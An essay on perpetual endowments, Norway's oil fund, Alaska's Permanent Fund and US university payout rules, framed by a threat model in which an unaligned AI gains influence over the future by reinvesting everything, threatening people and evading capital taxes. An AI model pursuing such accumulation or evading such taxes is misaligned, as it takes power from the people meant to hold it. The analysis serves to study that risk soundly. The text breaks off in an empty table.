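# Perpetual endowments, sovereign wealth funds and trusts as ways for people to keep their share of wealth

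## Why the rate of spending decides who holds the wealth later

A perpetual endowment is invested wealth that is meant to last while its returns pay for something. The idea is very old and takes several legal forms. A waqf, the endowment of Islamic law, ties property to its founder's stipulations, traditionally forever. Universities and charitable foundations use their investment earnings to pay for salaries, scholarships or grants. In a trust, a trustee holds property for beneficiaries or for a purpose, on the founder's terms, and the law now allows some family trusts to last forever. States run similar but larger funds, called sovereign wealth funds, and Norway's oil fund is the best known. Whoever runs such a fund has to decide every year how much to spend and how much to leave invested.

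Over decades, the rate of spending also determines how large the fund is relative to everyone else's wealth. Some AI researchers have become interested in this because an unaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users do not share, might reinvest everything it earns.

### Ninety-nine parts against one

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, imagined a world in which unaligned AI (AI that does not do what its users intend) controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. He asked whether people could then expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. He hoped so because of a symmetry argument. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each has as many resources as the AI. If every group is also as good as the AI at gaining influence, no group should end up with less than the AI, and together the groups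 should keep 99% of the influence.

The argument builds on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which deals with games where players divide a fixed total. In one example, every player picks an action, and those who picked the most popular one split the prize. A coalition of more than half the players can choose an action at random, all play it, and win every time, while an outsider wins a share only by luck. Because a minority cannot count on getting its proportional share, Taylor looks for good general strategies only for majorities. People who hold 99% of everything are well above that threshold.

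Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying, and "flexible" means that people can decide later what to use the influence for. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected to the name. Dai understood the practical idea as trying to make the assumption true, which is worth doing only if an equal share of influence would get people most of what they want and the job is not too hard. Christiano replied that he had meant something one assumes for the sake of an argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal.

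Applied to money, the assumption means that an AI working for people would find the same investments as an unaligned AI and earn the same return. Christiano had in mind an instruction like "make money and keep the owner in control of the profits", and a fund managed by an AI would be about the simplest example.

He listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Several involve something that an unaligned AI can do and people cannot: it might threaten to kill people, for instance, and be less fragile itself if they threatened it in return. The eleventh needs no such difference in ability. People care about things other than the long run, and they use up resources on them. In Christiano's example the AI puts everything it has into influencing the future and people put in only a tenth. That makes 1 part against 9.9, and he would not be too surprised if the AI ended up with 10% of the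 influence where it began with 1%. (The division gives 9.2%.)

Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing, and that a majority might take back even that advantage, for example by taxing savers. Dai was not sure the advantage would come only once. Who is right depends on what people do with their wealth year after year, and working that out takes a few definitions and a little algebra.

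### The two-owner formula

A fund's principal is its invested wealth, as distinct from the returns it earns. Its real return is the yearly gain on its investments after inflation, and its payout rate is the percentage of its value that its managers spend in a year. Suppose a fund of 100 million gains 5 million after inflation and its managers spend 3 million. The real return is 5%, the payout rate is 3%, and the principal grows to 102 million. If the world's total wealth was 10 billion at the start of the year, the fund held 1% of it. If everyone else earned 5% and spent nothing, the fund's share falls to about 0.97% by the end of the year, although the fund is 2 million richer.

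Wealth here means patient capital owned by people: shares, land, buildings and machines that they hold and leave invested. It does not include what economists call "human capital", the skills that make a person's work worth paying for. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term this way when it predicts that human capital will stop mattering to the distribution of income. The paper argues that as AI takes over production, capital's share of income should approach 100%, and only the ownership of capital will then determine how income is distributed.

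Now let people own wealth H and the AI own wealth A, and let both earn the same real return r. People spend a fraction s of their wealth each year and the AI spends a fraction a. Then H grows at the rate r − s, and A grows at the rate r − a. The ratio H/A therefore grows at the difference between these rates:

(r − s) − (r − a) = a − s

The return drops out. If people spend three percentage points more of their wealth than the AI does, the ratio shrinks by about 3% a year, whether the investments earn 1% or 20%. After t years of continuous compounding it stands at

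H/A = (H₀/A₀) × e^(−(s − a)t)

where H₀ and A₀ are the starting amounts, and the two owners are equal when t = ln(H₀/A₀)/(s − a).

In Christiano's starting point, people hold 99 times as much wealth as the AI. If both earn the same return, and people spend 3% of their wealth a year while the AI spends nothing, the AI's wealth equals theirs after about 153 years (the natural logarithm of 99, 4.595, divided by 0.03). If people spend 5%, this takes about 92 years.

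| Years from the start | People's share if they spend 3% a year | People's share if they spend 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 40.0% |
| 150 | 52.4% | 5.2% |
| 200 | 19.7% | 0.4% |

The decline is slow at first. At a 3% payout rate, people lose about three hundredths of a percentage point in the first year, too little to show up in statistics, but around the halfway mark they lose three quarters of a point every year. The replicator equation from evolutionary game theory produces this S-shaped path. Neil Crawford (2024) uses it in *Should we expect the future to be good?* to model how groups with different values grow within a population, and also starts one group at 1% against 99%. A group's share changes in proportion to the gap between its own growth rate and the population's average. If every owner earns the same return, that gap depends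 only on spending, so an owner gains share by spending a smaller fraction of its wealth than the wealth-weighted average and loses share by spending a larger one.

A big head start helps less than its size suggests, because it enters the formula only through its logarithm. If the AI began with one part in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, people who spend 3% would gain about 77 years. Cutting their payout rate to 1.5% instead would gain them 153 years.

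This argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the people's fund earns the same return as the AI, which strategy-stealing would have to make possible. If the fund earns a percentage point less each year, it loses exactly as much share as it would by spending another point. The second is that the gap in spending lasts for a century or more. Crawford is rightly cautious about this kind of assumption. In one version of his model, a fanatical group that starts at 0.2% of the population overtakes a larger and better-intentioned one because it grows faster, but he calls it rather implausible that any such group would keep the faster rate for good. An AI that never spends might be more likely to keep its advantage than a human movement, since it has no heirs who could change course, but this is a guess about AI that the algebra cannot confirm.

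### Keeping the principal and losing the share

Whether people grow poorer before the AI draws level depends on both their payout rate and their return. If the real return and the payout rate are both 3%, people's wealth stays at 99 forever, while the AI's grows from 1 to 99 in 153 years. The managers have met the usual standard for an endowment, which is to spend the returns and preserve the principal. With a return of 5% and the same payout rate, people are about 21 times richer after 153 years but own only half of all wealth. With a return of 1%, their wealth falls from 99 to less than 5 over the same period. The AI draws level after 153 years in all three cases.

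A fund that spends its whole real return keeps its principal but loses share to any owner who spends less. It loses share faster when returns are high, because it then spends more. At a steady 10% return, a fund that starts with 99 times the wealth of an owner who spends nothing would fall to parity with that owner in 46 years.

If people are 21 times richer, their share of wealth may not matter to a pensioner or a student on a scholarship, because what they can buy depends on how much the fund pays out, and it pays out more than ever. The share does matter for anything the owners have to divide among themselves, such as land, votes in a company, or the say in what happens in the long run, which was Christiano's subject. The halfway mark also matters because Taylor's argument protects majorities and Christiano's idea of taxing savers needs a majority to pass the tax, so both remedies weaken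 as people approach that mark, when they would want them most.

Early on, the tax would not have to be large. If people hold 99 times as much wealth as the AI and spend 3% of it a year, an annual levy of just under 3% on the AI's wealth, paid to people, would keep the ratio constant. Keeping the levy in force is harder. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that under any scheme funded by taxes on capital, owners may evade the tax, move capital abroad or misstate its value, and they have a motive to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their own income. An AI more capable than the tax office would presumably be good at all of these.

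### A one-time loss or a steady drain

The formula is compatible with Christiano's "one-time advantage", though it looks worse for people. If people spend 3% a year for 77 years and then stop, they have a tenth of what they would have had by saving everything, and the ratio is 9.9 to 1, which matches his example exactly. The loss is one-time because the spending ends. If people keep spending 3% a year forever, their share keeps falling towards zero.

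A ratio of 9.9 to 1 can also arise when people spend at different rates, which is why endowments matter. If the owners of a tenth of human wealth never spend it while everyone else spends freely, the spenders' wealth becomes negligible beside the AI's, but the untouched tenth keeps pace and the ratio settles at 9.9 to 1. Christiano suggested considering only people's long-term preferences, and the untouched tenth is roughly how those preferences would look as an investment portfolio. His optimism therefore depends on some human wealth being left unspent, or being spent only as fast as the AI spends its own.

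Economists described this mechanism long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) considered families that live forever and differ only in how heavily they discount the future. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate keep saving, while those whose rate is above it spend down their wealth. He concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Ramsey's thrifty families eventually stop saving because he assumed a finite income beyond which they could want nothing more, but an AI with open-ended goals might never reach such a point.

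Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued that natural selection eventually favours patience. More patient investors accumulate much of the wealth, and the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then. He found this encouraging because he expected people's long-term values to be mostly altruistic. It would not be encouraging if the most patient investor were an unaligned AI.

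The most patient people do not always end up with all the wealth. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add population growth to a standard model, with newcomers arriving without capital. They prove that the economy can then settle in either of two states. In one, the most patient own all the capital, as Ramsey supposed, and in the other, less patient people keep some of it. Their model also includes labour, which the two-owner formula leaves out. People with wages can spend without drawing on their principal, so for them the payout rate in the formula should count only what they spend beyond their wages. While labour is scarce, savers also help workers, because accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages, as Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If wages fade as capital takes over the whole of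 income, people will have to pay for everything they consume out of what they own.

Somebody would then have to save, and the burden may fall very unevenly. Philip Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, studied donors who care about the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the less patient donors have a first-mover advantage: they do all the early spending and leave the later years entirely to the more patient. Humanity's future share of wealth resembles such a cause, because everyone would benefit from it and those content to leave the saving to others can go on spending.

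Even a founder who means to save forever has to hand the fund to successors. Christiano pointed out in 2013 that a foundation meant to last for generations must hire staff, and that over time its values drift back towards those of the people it hires from. A payout rate of zero therefore lasts only as long as each new trustee is willing to leave the money alone. The founder needs a binding arrangement that makes it hard for later decision-makers to spend the principal or change the rules.

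## Norway's oil fund and its spending rule

Norway's parliament, the Storting, decides every year how much of the country's oil fund to spend. A rule from 2001 guides the decision, but no law obliges the Storting to follow it. Even so, the fund has grown to around 400% of the country's GDP, or roughly 370,000 dollars for each resident, according to Blöchliger and Jin in the OECD's 2026 survey of Norway.

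### From the oil fields to the budget

The fund is formally called the Government Pension Fund Global, although nobody has a personal pension claim on it. The state pays its whole net cash flow from oil and gas into the fund, as the Norwegian Ministry of Finance explains in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026). Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money abroad and stays close to the ministry's benchmark of 70% shares and 30% bonds, with slightly more than half of the total in the United States. The government then draws on the fund to cover the non-oil deficit, which is the gap between the state's spending and revenue, excluding petroleum from both.

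In *The Revised National Budget* (2026), the Norwegian Ministry of Finance expects the government to receive 686 billion kroner from petroleum in 2026 and to withdraw 466 billion from the fund to cover the non-oil deficit. The remaining 219 billion stays in the fund, along with about 428 billion in interest and dividends.

Changes in share prices now affect the fund's value more than oil money does. In 2025 the fund returned 15.1%, measured in the currencies it holds, and earned 2,362 billion kroner, while net transfers from the state added 327 billion. A stronger krone reduced the fund's value in kroner by 1,155 billion but did not change what it could buy abroad. At the end of the year the fund was worth 21,268 billion kroner.

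Investment returns also account for most of what the fund has accumulated, according to *Withdrawals from the GPFG and potential trade-offs* (2023), a discussion note from Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund. Petroleum revenue and a weaker krone supplied the rest. Very little came from beating the market. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the benchmark. Norges Bank has beaten that benchmark by an average of 0.12 percentage points a year over two decades, but trailed it by 0.28 points in 2025. The managers' main achievement has been to earn the market's return at low cost, which was 0.038% of assets last year.

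### Three per cent, on average

Norway's 2001 fiscal guideline ties spending from the fund, over time, to the fund's expected real return. This is meant to preserve the principal so that later generations receive the same real income from it. Under the guideline, governments should also spend more in downturns and less in good years, and when the fund's value changes sharply, they should adjust spending over several years.

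The ministry first put the expected real return at 4% and lowered it to 3% with the 2018 budget. For a fund of today's size, that one percentage point is worth about 213 billion kroner a year. The cut was made easier by the fact that governments were not spending the full 4%. While the 4% estimate still applied, a commission led by the economist Øystein Thøgersen found that withdrawals were well below the expected return because the fund had grown so fast, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. If the ministry ever raised its estimate, the guideline would allow a higher payout rate.

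Governments use the structural non-oil deficit to measure their spending against the guideline. This is an estimate of what the non-oil deficit would be if the economy were on trend, excluding one-off items. A limit on the actual deficit would force a government to cut spending in a recession, when tax receipts fall and spending on unemployment benefits rises, and would let it spend the extra tax revenue in a boom.

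The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* shows how much the adjustment can matter. The budget proposal for that year put the actual deficit at 452.2 billion kroner. The ministry added 13.6 billion for taxes and unemployment benefits that deviated from trend, 19.4 billion for interest and transfers from Norges Bank, and 94.2 billion for special accounting matters, which brought the structural deficit to 579.4 billion. The largest correction was mainly due to a change in tax collection. The Storting had ended an old deduction scheme on 1 January 2026, so the last instalment under that scheme arrived in the same year as nearly a full year's tax under the new one. A limit on the actual deficit would have let the government commit this temporary revenue to permanent spending.

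The drawback of this method is that the Storting relies on an estimate made by the same ministry that wants to spend the money. The ministry lowered its estimate of the 2025 structural deficit from 534 billion kroner in the autumn of 2025 to 511 billion the following May.

Governments aim for less than 3% in ordinary years. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance has calculated that spending 2.7% in normal times works out at 3% over time, since crises push the figure up. Recent budgets have stayed close to that number:

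| Budget | Structural deficit, billion kroner | Share of the fund | Share of mainland trend GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, as proposed in autumn 2025 | 579.4 | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| 2026, as adopted | 584.0 | 2.8% | 13.2% |
| 2026, as revised in May | 579.0 | 2.7% | 12.6% |
| 2026, as estimated in October | 583.4 | 2.7% | not given |
| 2027, as proposed in October 2026 | 608.4 | 2.7% | not given |

Mainland GDP leaves out oil, gas and shipping. The share fell from 13.2% to 12.6% partly because Norway's statistical office raised its GDP figures in between. The October numbers come from the Reuters report *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen* (Solsvik and Wagner, 2026).

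Planned spending hardly changed between the original proposal and the May revision, but its share of the fund fell from 2.8% to 2.7% because the fund started the year at 21,258 billion kroner rather than the 20,500 billion the ministry had assumed. Rising markets can therefore help a government keep to the guideline without cutting spending.

### What a steady percentage does to the budget

Norway's spending from the fund has grown relative to its economy but stayed almost flat as a percentage of the fund, so that percentage gives a misleading impression of restraint. From 2024 to 2026, the spending rose from 9.9% to 12.6% of mainland trend GDP, but only from 2.6% to 2.7% of the fund. Withdrawals paid for 3% of government spending in 2001 and 24% in 2025, according to Blöchliger and Jin, and the government's original proposal for 2026 put the figure at 26.8%.

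The fraction of the budget that the fund pays for equals the payout rate multiplied by the size of the fund relative to the budget. If the fund grows faster than the budget, a constant payout rate pays for a growing fraction of state spending, and hospitals, pensions and schools come to depend more on foreign share prices.

If the fund lost 30% of its value and did not recover, keeping the payout rate at 2.7% would require a 30% cut in spending from the fund. In the 2026 budget, that would be about 174 billion kroner, or 8% of all government expenditure. The same crash in 2001 would have required a cut of less than 1% of expenditure. If the government kept its spending unchanged, the payout rate would rise to 3.9%, well above the expected return, and the principal would shrink every year until the government cut spending or market gains made a cut unnecessary. The guideline allows a gradual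 adjustment, so the likely outcome is between the two.

Smaller swings are already routine. The fund fell from above 20,000 billion kroner in February 2025 to just under 18,000 billion in April, then rose again over the summer. In the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund* (2026), finance minister Jens Stoltenberg puts the country's financial wealth at roughly five times the value of the petroleum still in the ground, so Norway is now more exposed to world markets than to the oil price.

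The International Monetary Fund (IMF) criticises the rule largely because of this exposure. In *Norway Selected Issues*, Vargas (2025) praises the framework for turning oil into lasting financial wealth but argues that it makes fiscal policy pro-cyclical, meaning that the state spends more in booms and may have to cut back in slumps. When the fund grows, the guideline allows more spending, whether or not the economy needs it. A sustained fall in oil prices or a market crash could force cuts at a bad time. Vargas also cites research by Bjørnland and Thorsrud suggesting that Norwegian fiscal policy has followed commodity prices more closely since the rule came in, although most people assume the rule weakened that link.

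Blöchliger and Jin make a similar complaint and add that governments used the extra money from the fund mostly to expand spending programmes and much less to cut taxes. A temporary rise in asset prices can pay for a programme that voters then expect to keep. Public spending as a share of mainland GDP is now the highest in the OECD, although allowing for the tax Norway collects on welfare payments would lower the figure by about five percentage points.

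Both recommend a second rule that would directly limit spending growth. Sweden, for example, sets a ceiling on central government spending three years ahead, while Norway budgets one year at a time. As an alternative, Vargas considers lowering the payout rate in asset booms and raising it in downturns, but he thinks frequent changes would make the rule less credible and less simple. This is a fair worry, since the rule depends on people remembering one number. Yet a spending ceiling would need the same political restraint as the guideline, and Norway has not yet acted on the OECD's earlier advice to adopt one.

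### Testing other rules on a computer

Another option is to pay out only the dividends, interest and rent the fund earns. IPE reported that a majority of one advisory committee favoured a sustainable level of cash flow as the guide for spending, because cash flow is steadier than market value. Norges Bank Investment Management had already tested this idea and several others in its 2023 note, though the note does not necessarily express the institution's view.

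Its economists built a model of world asset prices, the Norwegian economy, the krone and petroleum revenue, and ran it 10,000 times over periods of up to 30 years. The simulated fund starts with 12,500 billion kroner, an expected real return of 3% and a deficit of 10% of mainland GDP. Each quarter it earns its return, receives oil revenue (in most of the runs) and pays out a withdrawal that depends on the rule:

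| Rule | What sets the withdrawal | Average deficit after 20 years, % of mainland GDP | Chance that the first year's withdrawal falls at least 5% short of cyclical needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Expected real return times the fund's value | about 9 | about 60% |
| Cash flow | Dividends and bond yields | about 8 | above 75% |
| Business cycle | The state's spending minus its non-oil revenue | 10 | the benchmark |
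| Adjusted business cycle | As above, with a gradual cut in the deficit | about 8 | almost none |

The preservation rule, the strict form of Norway's guideline, protects the principal well but does not adjust to the needs of the Norwegian economy. In the first simulated year, its withdrawals had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the business cycle rule, which suits the economy better but is dangerous in the long run. Without oil revenue, the business cycle rule left the fund with a roughly 5% chance of losing half its real value within 20 years and a nearly 30% chance within 30 years. Under the preservation rule, the chance stayed below 1% even after 30 years.

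Over a few years, however, the choice of rule hardly affected the fund, because swings in asset prices and the krone were much bigger than the differences in spending. This supports the guideline's exception for crises, since a government that spends heavily for only a year or two does little harm.

The economists proposed the adjusted business cycle rule as a compromise. Write Y for mainland GDP, and let spending and revenue normally take the shares α_S and α_R of it, which are 46% and 36% at the start. Temporary deviations from these shares are ε_S and ε_R. The withdrawal is then

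W = (α_S − k − α_R) × Y + (ε_S − ε_R) × Y

The second part lets the deficit widen in a recession. The term k in the first part gradually lowers the normal level of spending. It has a fixed component and a component that grows over time and with the gap between current spending and a lower target. In the simulations, this reduced the average deficit from 10% to about 8% of GDP over 20 years. The fund's risk of depletion was then only slightly higher than under the preservation rule, and the state could still spend freely in a recession.

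These results are good largely because the politicians in the model follow the formula. Under the preservation rule, a fall in the fund's value automatically reduces the permitted withdrawal. Under the adjusted rule, the Storting would have to reduce the deficit year after year while the fund might be at a record high, which seems hard for parties that have to win elections.

The cash flow rule would leave a larger fund after 20 years, since dividends are lower than the total return on shares, but it would leave the state short of money in almost all economic conditions. The lower spending would help the fund keep its share of the world's wealth, but Norwegian governments have had little reason to want that, because they aim to preserve the fund's real value and pay for the welfare state.

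### When the oil money stops

Norway's fund has so far avoided much of the loss in its share of wealth that a 3% payout rate would normally cause. In 2026, petroleum revenue should add about 3.2% to the fund, and withdrawals should take out about 2.2%. The withdrawals are below the official 2.7% because unusual tax receipts reduced the actual deficit. The fund should therefore grow about one percentage point more that year than the wealth of an owner who earns the same return, spends nothing and has no oil.

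Norway's petroleum will run out. With no inflow and a payout rate of 2.7%, the fund's size relative to the wealth of an owner who earns the same return and spends none of it would halve in about 26 years, or in 23 years at a rate of 3%. If the remaining oil and gas are worth a fifth as much as the fund, as Stoltenberg's comparison implies, adding their full value now would delay this by only about seven years.

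The fund would also shrink relative to Norway's own economy. Norges Bank Investment Management simulated the preservation rule without oil revenue and found that the fund kept its real value on average over 20 years. But the economy grew, so the deficit the fund could finance fell from 10% to about 7.5% of mainland GDP.

Spending a fund's average return each year can still shrink its principal. Suppose a fund gains 20% after inflation in one year and loses 14% in the next, for an average return of 3%. If its managers pay out 3 points each year, it grows by 17% and then shrinks by 17%, ending almost 3% smaller than it began. Some economists therefore argue for spending no more than the geometric average return, which accounts for this effect. In the note's model, the difference between the two averages mattered only over very long periods, but a perpetual fund has to last that long.

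Projections for Norway look worse because they do not assume that politicians will follow the rule. In the OECD's baseline, which assumes no change of policy, Blöchliger and Jin project that the fund will peak in 2033 and decline to about 110% of GDP by 2060. The structural deficit would reach 5.6% of the fund by 2040. Keeping it at 3% would require spending cuts or tax increases of 0.15% to 0.4% of GDP a year, especially over the next decade. None of these adjustments is drastic, but each government would have to make one while an ageing population demanded more spending.

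### What holds the Storting to the rule

The 3% guideline is a principle that the Storting can set aside with an ordinary budget vote. The one relevant restriction in law is section 7 of the Government Pension Fund Act, which bars the central government from borrowing to finance its budget as long as the fund has capital. Norges Bank Investment Management mentions the ban only to explain why its model leaves out debt, but the ban also prevents a government from leaving the fund untouched, borrowing as much as it likes and claiming to have kept the rule. Overspending therefore shows up as a withdrawal from the fund, though the ban does not limit how large that withdrawal may be.

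The arrangement otherwise depends on political agreement and habit. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, successive governments and parliaments have backed the fund's structure, the guideline and the investment strategy. The Storting endorses the main decisions about risk, so parties that complain about losses after a crash have usually voted for the share of equities that caused them. A public advisory council on fiscal policy checks each year whether governments follow the rules. Its February 2026 opinion found that the 2026 budget relied on one-off revenues, as MojaNorwegia reported in *Experts Criticize Norway's Budget. They Calculate How to Save 40 Billion Kroner*.

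Spending rose above 3% of the fund in both 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. Blöchliger and Jin write that the pandemic measures required a violation of the long-term norm. On another reading, a single year can hardly breach the guideline, because it applies to spending "over time" and provides for more in a crisis. Later spending is a better guide to how the rule works. IPE reported that the government used 3.6% of the fund in 2021 and proposed 2.6% for 2022. Finance minister Jan Tore Sanner presented that reduction a month after his party lost the election, and his successors have kept the figure between 2.6% and 2.7% in the three most recent years.

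This is decent evidence that the custom is real, but weaker evidence that it would last through a bad decade. From the start of 2020 to the start of 2026, the fund more than doubled in value, so governments could spend a smaller percentage of it and still spend more kroner. Norges Bank's economists call the past two decades relatively benign and point out that even the fall in expected returns never forced a cut in spending. Vargas notes growing calls to use more of the returns now, for welfare, climate projects or infrastructure, and expects resistance to any reform that would limit access to the fund.

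In the bargaining over the 2027 budget, the Labour government had no majority and needed support from four other parties. MojaNorwegia's *Budget 2027* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026, four parties had agreed on a budget but were still five votes short, with the vote due on 7 December. The biggest dispute was over fuel taxes rather than the spending guideline, which may be a sign that the parties largely accept the guideline, although every concession still has to be paid for.

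Alaska, unlike Norway, protects its oil wealth in its constitution. Since 1976 at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties have gone into the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state may invest but not spend. The legislature can spend the earnings by a simple majority, and since 1982 it has used them to pay residents a yearly dividend. State law contains a formula for the dividend, but in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it after oil revenue had collapsed. A year later the state's supreme court held that the dividend needs an annual appropriation like other spending.

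A 2018 law set the yearly draw from Alaska's Permanent Fund at a percentage of the fund's average value over five years. The rate is now 5%, nearly twice Norway's. If a fund pays out 5% a year and receives no new money, its size relative to the wealth of an owner who earns the same returns and spends nothing halves in about 14 years. Alaska's draw funds both the dividend and the state's budget, and the dividend fell from 3,284 dollars in 2022 to 1,000 dollars in 2025. The draw must also come from the account that holds the fund's earnings, which a few poor years could empty even though the protected principal remained. The fund's trustees have therefore proposed merging the two accounts and putting a limit on the draw into the constitution, which would require approval by two thirds of each legislative chamber and a majority of voters.

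## University endowments and their payout rules

American universities with endowments share Norway's aim of preserving a fund for later generations. In *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), the Yale economist James Tobin called the trustees of an endowed institution "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". The trustees he had in mind assume that their university will last forever, and they want to know how much they can spend every year without ever having to stop. Tobin called that amount permanent endowment income.

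To meet this standard, a fund must keep supporting the same activities. If it pays for ten professors today, it should pay for ten a century from now, so the principal has to grow as fast as salaries and the university's other costs. A $1 billion fund that earns 7.5% a year while those costs rise by 2.5% has a permanent income of about $50 million a year. Tobin did not let trustees count on future gifts. A gift raises spending only after it arrives, and it then pays for new activities.

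### Three formulas and a crash

Nobody knows the future return that Tobin's definition depends on, so universities use a formula, usually with a target rate of about 5%. The most common one applies the target rate to an average of past values:

payout = target rate × average value of the fund over three years

About three quarters of the institutions in one survey used a moving average of this kind, as Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Endowment Spending Rules*. A university can also take last year's payout and raise it by inflation, which gives departments a stable budget but ignores the market. Stanford introduced a mix of the two approaches:

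payout = w × last year's payout + (1 − w) × target rate × value of the fund

Yale gives last year's payout a weight of 80% and gives the other 20% to its target rate of 5.25% times the fund's value at the start of the previous year. It then adjusts the sum for inflation. Amherst College gives last year's payout a weight of 70% and applies the other 30% to a three-year average.

Suppose a university has $1,000 million, earns 5% a year after inflation and spends $50 million a year, so its principal holds steady. In year 1 its investments lose 25%, which together with that year's spending leaves $700 million at the start of year 2. After that, the investments earn 5% a year again. The table shows the payout under each formula in millions of dollars, after inflation, with a target rate of 5% throughout and Yale's weights for the mix.

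| Year | Three-year average | Last year's payout plus inflation | Yale-style mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the crash) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 39.8 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 50.0 | 44.5 |
| 6 | 34.2 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| 11 | 34.2 | 50.0 | 34.6 |
| Fund at the start of year 11 | 684 | 535 | 623 |
| Long run | 684, paying 34.2 | empty in year 26 | 600, paying 30 |

Postponing a cut uses up principal. A university that immediately cut its payout to 5% of the fund's current value would spend 35 million a year and keep its 700 million forever. With the Yale-style mix, it would make milder cuts for about a decade, then permanently spend 5 million a year less than if it had cut immediately. Trustees who add inflation to last year's payout avoid any cut until the money runs out, so they have to be ready to abandon the formula after a bad crash. Avery and colleagues ran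 a similar test on Yale with a single 25% loss in 2024–25, and found that spending also settled at a much lower level.

In a rising market the delay has the opposite effect. If a fund grows by 7% a year, 5% of its three-year average is only about 4.7% of its current value. A long boom therefore lowers the payout rate without any decision by the trustees, so the fund's share of wealth shrinks a little more slowly.

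### What donors and the law allow

Anglo-American courts generally refuse to enforce perpetual restrictions on property but make an exception for charity. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, explains that a donor can therefore require a university to keep the principal of a gift intact forever. The rest of an endowment is "quasi-endowment", money that trustees chose to save and are free to spend. In 1985 it made up 34% of the average university's endowment, and Avery and colleagues found that it stayed near 30% from 2008 to 2022. A survey from the late 1960s suggests that trustees sometimes had more freedom than they realised, because 22% of the money that a typical college classed as permanently restricted had no such restriction.

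Donors also restrict how universities can spend the payout. Avery and colleagues point out that if half of an endowment were restricted to purposes the university didn't need, a 5% payout from the whole endowment would equal 10% of the useful half. Most restrictions are probably less limiting than that. For example, a university that receives a scholarship fund can move the money it was already spending on scholarships to something else.

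The main law governing whatever donors leave open is the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a 2006 model law that every state except Pennsylvania has adopted. A 1972 model law had protected the original dollar value of each gift, so a recent gift that fell below that value in a crash could pay out little or nothing. The 2006 Act removed that protection and lets trustees spend or save whatever is prudent, given the fund's purposes and how long the donor meant it to last. They must consider inflation, the expected total return, general economic conditions and the institution's other resources, among other things.

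States can add an optional clause to the Act under which courts presume that a payout is imprudent if it exceeds 7% of the fund's average value over at least the three preceding years. Trustees can rebut the presumption with evidence, and a payout below 7% is not automatically prudent. In the example above, the university that kept spending 50 million would exceed the 7% threshold in year 5. Pennsylvania has its own law, which lets trustees choose a payout between 2% and 7% of a similar average.

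American law discourages very high payouts but sets no minimum for universities, although private foundations have to pay out about 5% a year. Most states let charities accumulate income only as far as their purposes reasonably require, but Hansmann found no sign that anyone had ever used this doctrine to limit a university's savings. German law was stricter and, until 1985, required endowed institutions to spend all their investment income except capital gains. After that, they could add up to a quarter of this income to the principal.

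Congress has instead used a tax, which since 2017 has taken 1.4% of the net investment income of the richest private universities. When Tait wrote *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* in the spring of 2025, proposals before Congress would have raised the rate to 21% for some institutions. The law that passed in July 2025 was milder. It keeps the 1.4% rate for endowments of at least $500,000 per student and charges 4% above $750,000 and 8% above $2 million. It also exempts institutions with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students, including Amherst, which used to pay the tax.

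If a fund earns 7.7% a year and realises all its gains, an 8% tax costs it about 0.6% of its value annually, compared with 0.1% at the old rate. The tax reduces the fund's share of wealth as much as an equal increase in its payout would, but the university gets nothing in return. Each rate applies to all of a university's investment income, so a university just above a threshold could halve its tax bill by spending more or admitting more students to get below it. It is not yet clear whether any will do so. The new rates cover tax years that start after 2025, so they first applied in July 2026 to universities whose financial year begins in July.

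### Payouts, returns and gifts

In the year to June 2025, American colleges spent an average of 4.9% of their endowments and earned 10.9%, according to the latest survey by NACUBO, an association of college business officers, and the asset manager Commonfund. The 657 participating institutions held $944 billion. Their returns over ten years averaged 7.7% a year before inflation. They withdrew $33.4 billion during the year, 11% more than the year before. Almost half of what they spent under their payout formulas went to student aid. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, links the increase in withdrawals to disrupted federal funding and other financial pressures.

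Gifts hide much of the cost of this spending, as oil revenue does in Norway. The average net outflow after gifts and other additions was 2.2% of the fund's opening value, according to Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns*. At that rate, a fund takes just over 31 years to halve relative to the wealth of an owner who spends nothing, compared with about 14 years at the full 4.9%.

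Avery and colleagues collected a longer record, using tax filings for the fourteen years to June 2022 from the 187 private colleges with the largest endowments per student. They sorted the colleges by the size of their endowments in 2008. College costs rose by about 2.5% a year over the period. The last column of the table is the investment return minus spending and this rise in costs, which shows roughly how the funds would have fared without gifts.

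| Endowment in 2008 | Investment return | Gifts | Spending | Yearly growth without gifts, after cost increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
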